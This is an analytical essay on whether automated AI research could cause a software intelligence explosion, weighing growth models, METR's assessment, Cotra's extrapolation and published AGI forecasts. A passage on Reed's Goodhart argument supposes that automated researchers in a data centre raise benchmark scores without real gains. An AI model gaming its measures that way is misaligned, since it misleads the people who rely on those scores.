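In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research and computing power never limits them. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research. Let r be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as much labour is available to do it. So

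time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress slows even though the AI researchers keep getting better. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take about two years at r = 1.2 and about eight years at r = 0.8.

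Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that r is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without new chips. But Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers, and laboratories' computing power also grew over the same years. If some of the gains came from the extra experiments this allowed, the true r is lower.

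The model leaves out several factors. Forethought names fixed computing power as a major obstacle, since AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. People still direct most of the work. A large training run takes weeks or months, so doubling times can't keep shrinking indefinitely. The model also holds r constant, although r should fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware. New chips, which the model also omits, would make progress faster than it predicts.

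### Why the loop may not yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues allow for people and AI working together. They ask whether better AI would speed up its own improvement if a laboratory stopped adding staff and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI could automate all of AI research and still fail this test if new ideas became hard enough to find. The condition they derive is

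(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, and r is essentially the return to research. The simplest model assumes that the other two factors multiply to 1, so only r matters in that model.

They take an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and assume that the total input to research also triples, which makes r, the return to research, equal to 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace. Each 4.5-point gain in capability would therefore have to double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

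The observed figure was lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by its release Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from using Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, well below 1.

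Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to engineers' own tasks, which are just part of research. On the other hand, Anson Ho's personal guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

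A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress substantially. If the product is 0.56, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. Together these add up to 1% / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. As long as staff and computing power kept growing at their usual rates, software progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its speed without AI help, rather than keep accelerating.

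### Improvements that need more chips

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm is just as useful on a small computer as on a large one. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for capability, C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms always help in the first formula, but in the second they stop helping once A reaches T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers might then discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to use them. The second formula is deliberately extreme, but any dependence on scale weakens the loop when computing power is fixed.

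However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they were looking for them. Laboratories expected to have more chips each year, so they had little reason to work on methods for small computers. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different improvements, as university laboratories already do. Past dependence on scale is therefore better evidence of the direction research took than of what is possible.

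METR tested how far agents can get by themselves on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small model as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements early, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Interviews with human contestants suggested that each 1% gain took about $2,500 of human labour. So the agents were good at the easy part of optimisation, but further spending on them brought much less than further spending on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier result that is more favourable to AI. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

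### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). She was drawing on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Cotra first estimates how much AI must be helping. Capability depends on both software and training compute, and METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Software progress must therefore have sped up by more than overall progress did. If the two had contributed equally in the past, doubling the overall rate would require software to improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes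 from AI.

She also assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally and can partly replace each other, so research output grows with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day outside.

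The extrapolation assumes that this speed-up compounds, with better models making researchers faster still. How soon that leads to superintelligence depends on how quickly the speed-up grows. A laboratory moving at twice its old pace makes a year's worth of old progress in six months. If the next year's worth took three months, the next six weeks, and so on, the total would never exceed 12 months. If each took 90% as long as the last, the total would approach five years. If each took slightly longer than the last, progress would slow down. These numbers are invented for illustration. METR measured only about one doubling of speed, which is too little to show which case applies.

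Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain, and she hadn't seen the unredacted report. According to Mother Jones, she agrees that much more and better evidence is the most urgent need in the debate.

### Whether METR's findings change the earlier calculation

METR's assessment, published seven weeks after the one by Cunningham and colleagues, makes feedback from AI harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, and under those conditions even a product of 0.56 could eventually make software improve about twice as fast.

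Cotra's numbers don't raise the earlier estimate either. She assumes that research effort grows with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour amounts to only 3.2 times the effort, while Cunningham and colleagues had already counted a fourfold gain in full. Anthropic's best internal models are also more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain per point would be below 9%. But the recent gain matters for the next model, and it could be much larger than an average over almost two years. Outsiders can't calculate it because METR's public report leaves out most of the relevant evidence.

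The findings are more informative about whether researchers can replace chips. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort. If AI is making software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, chips and researchers can't be such strong complements, at least at Anthropic at present. An overall speed-up of 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, would still be compatible with that limit.

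### What a data centre can measure

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doesn't expect general superintelligence to follow quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that automated researchers sealed in a data centre could raise all their benchmark scores without getting much better at the tasks the benchmarks are meant to measure.

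Tom Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that for most valuable work the records needed for practice don't exist. The web contains advice on running a company or negotiating a ceasefire, but no step-by-step record of thousands of people doing these things and what happened next. Programming is the exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Better sample efficiency wouldn't fill the gap, since a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some.

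Reed thinks simulation wouldn't fill it either. Automated researchers would have to judge success at tasks they didn't yet understand, and automatic graders are unreliable even in programming. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product. AI companies would therefore have to release their systems into the economy, persuade customers to share data, and wait for results.

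He anticipates the reply that automated researchers could invent continual learning first and then learn everything else after leaving the data centre. He doubts this because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

That may be the weakest step. A data centre can hold many unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific datasets, and researchers can measure how quickly a candidate method learns each one. ARC-AGI-3 is already a small test of this kind. A method that learned hundreds of these quickly might also learn an office job quickly, though nobody could be sure without testing it on one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that systems aimed at benchmarks might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates its weights in use, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

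A reader replying to Reed pointed out that laboratories can release models first in industries where deployment is easy, such as online software, and learn from those. Anthropic already has paying customers in many industries. Reed's argument rules out a sudden jump before the rest of the economy is involved, but it is compatible with steady progress by this route.

METR's findings fit his view fairly well, since they concern well-specified tasks. So does the evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than in benchmarks. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Anthropic, the fastest-improving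 laboratory, could be an exception, since it hasn't published comparable figures and Naam uses little or no data from it.

### Dated forecasts

Forecasters seem to disagree more than they do because they give dates for different events. Jack Clark forecasts a system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

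In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines its Automated Coder milestone as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. The later milestones, as thezvi describes them in *Quickly, There's No Time*, are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do all white-collar work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the group's original forecast.

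For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters with strong past records about AGI. It counted a system as AGI only if it was better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Toby Ord's forecast comes from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute.

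| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Human level in mid-2027, superintelligence by early 2028 | Research labour, which AI can supply |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (median) | Research labour |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 | None specified |
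| Jack Clark | May 2026 | Successor without human help: 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Engineering, which AI can mostly do |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | "Appreciable slowing in 2027+" | Compute |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | Research labour, especially good judgement |

Clark's forecast depends on the view that most research is optimisation. He cites an Anthropic test in which a model must speed up the training of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Because the test has a clear score, it is good evidence about engineering but weak evidence about choosing what to work on. Clark gives a 40% chance that the system he forecasts will not exist by the end of 2028, which allows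 for the possibility that a necessary idea is still missing.

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automating it completely. In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team judged that progress had run at about two thirds of the pace they expected, and put AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April, Kokotajlo had moved his date for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

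After METR's report, the group moved its forecast back close to the original. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The longer forecast had assumed that partly automated research would bring only a small speed-up, and the report bore directly on that assumption. thezvi relays the group's view that, if METR's estimate is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the original scenario. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration now seen in benchmarks and other evidence.

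Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and a co-inventor of a widely used training method, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research, as it already has with mathematics (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Cotra, Lifland and Mowshowitz were all responding to METR's report, so their agreement counts for less than if each had separate evidence.

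The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask its panel which bottleneck is holding AI back. A date around 2050 fits the view that AI lacks something fundamental, but also slow growth in computing power or the demanding definition. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's dates are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration in narrow capabilities, although rapid benchmark gains would not by themselves produce a system that could do every office job.

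Ord comes closest to the view that compute sets the pace, because he expects further gains from reinforcement learning to require much more compute. If he is right, progress should slow noticeably in 2027 even as AI does more of the research, whereas the AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up that year.

Fast forecasts have already missed their dates or come close to missing them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. AI has since helped settle long-standing problems in mathematics, but the prediction was about most disciplines.

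Sceptical forecasts have also looked too low this year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines better algorithms with more computing power. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is already about two times, though it uses a different measure and covers only one company.

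The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Laboratories might agree to slow down, however, and local opposition to data centres could limit the number of chips in use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
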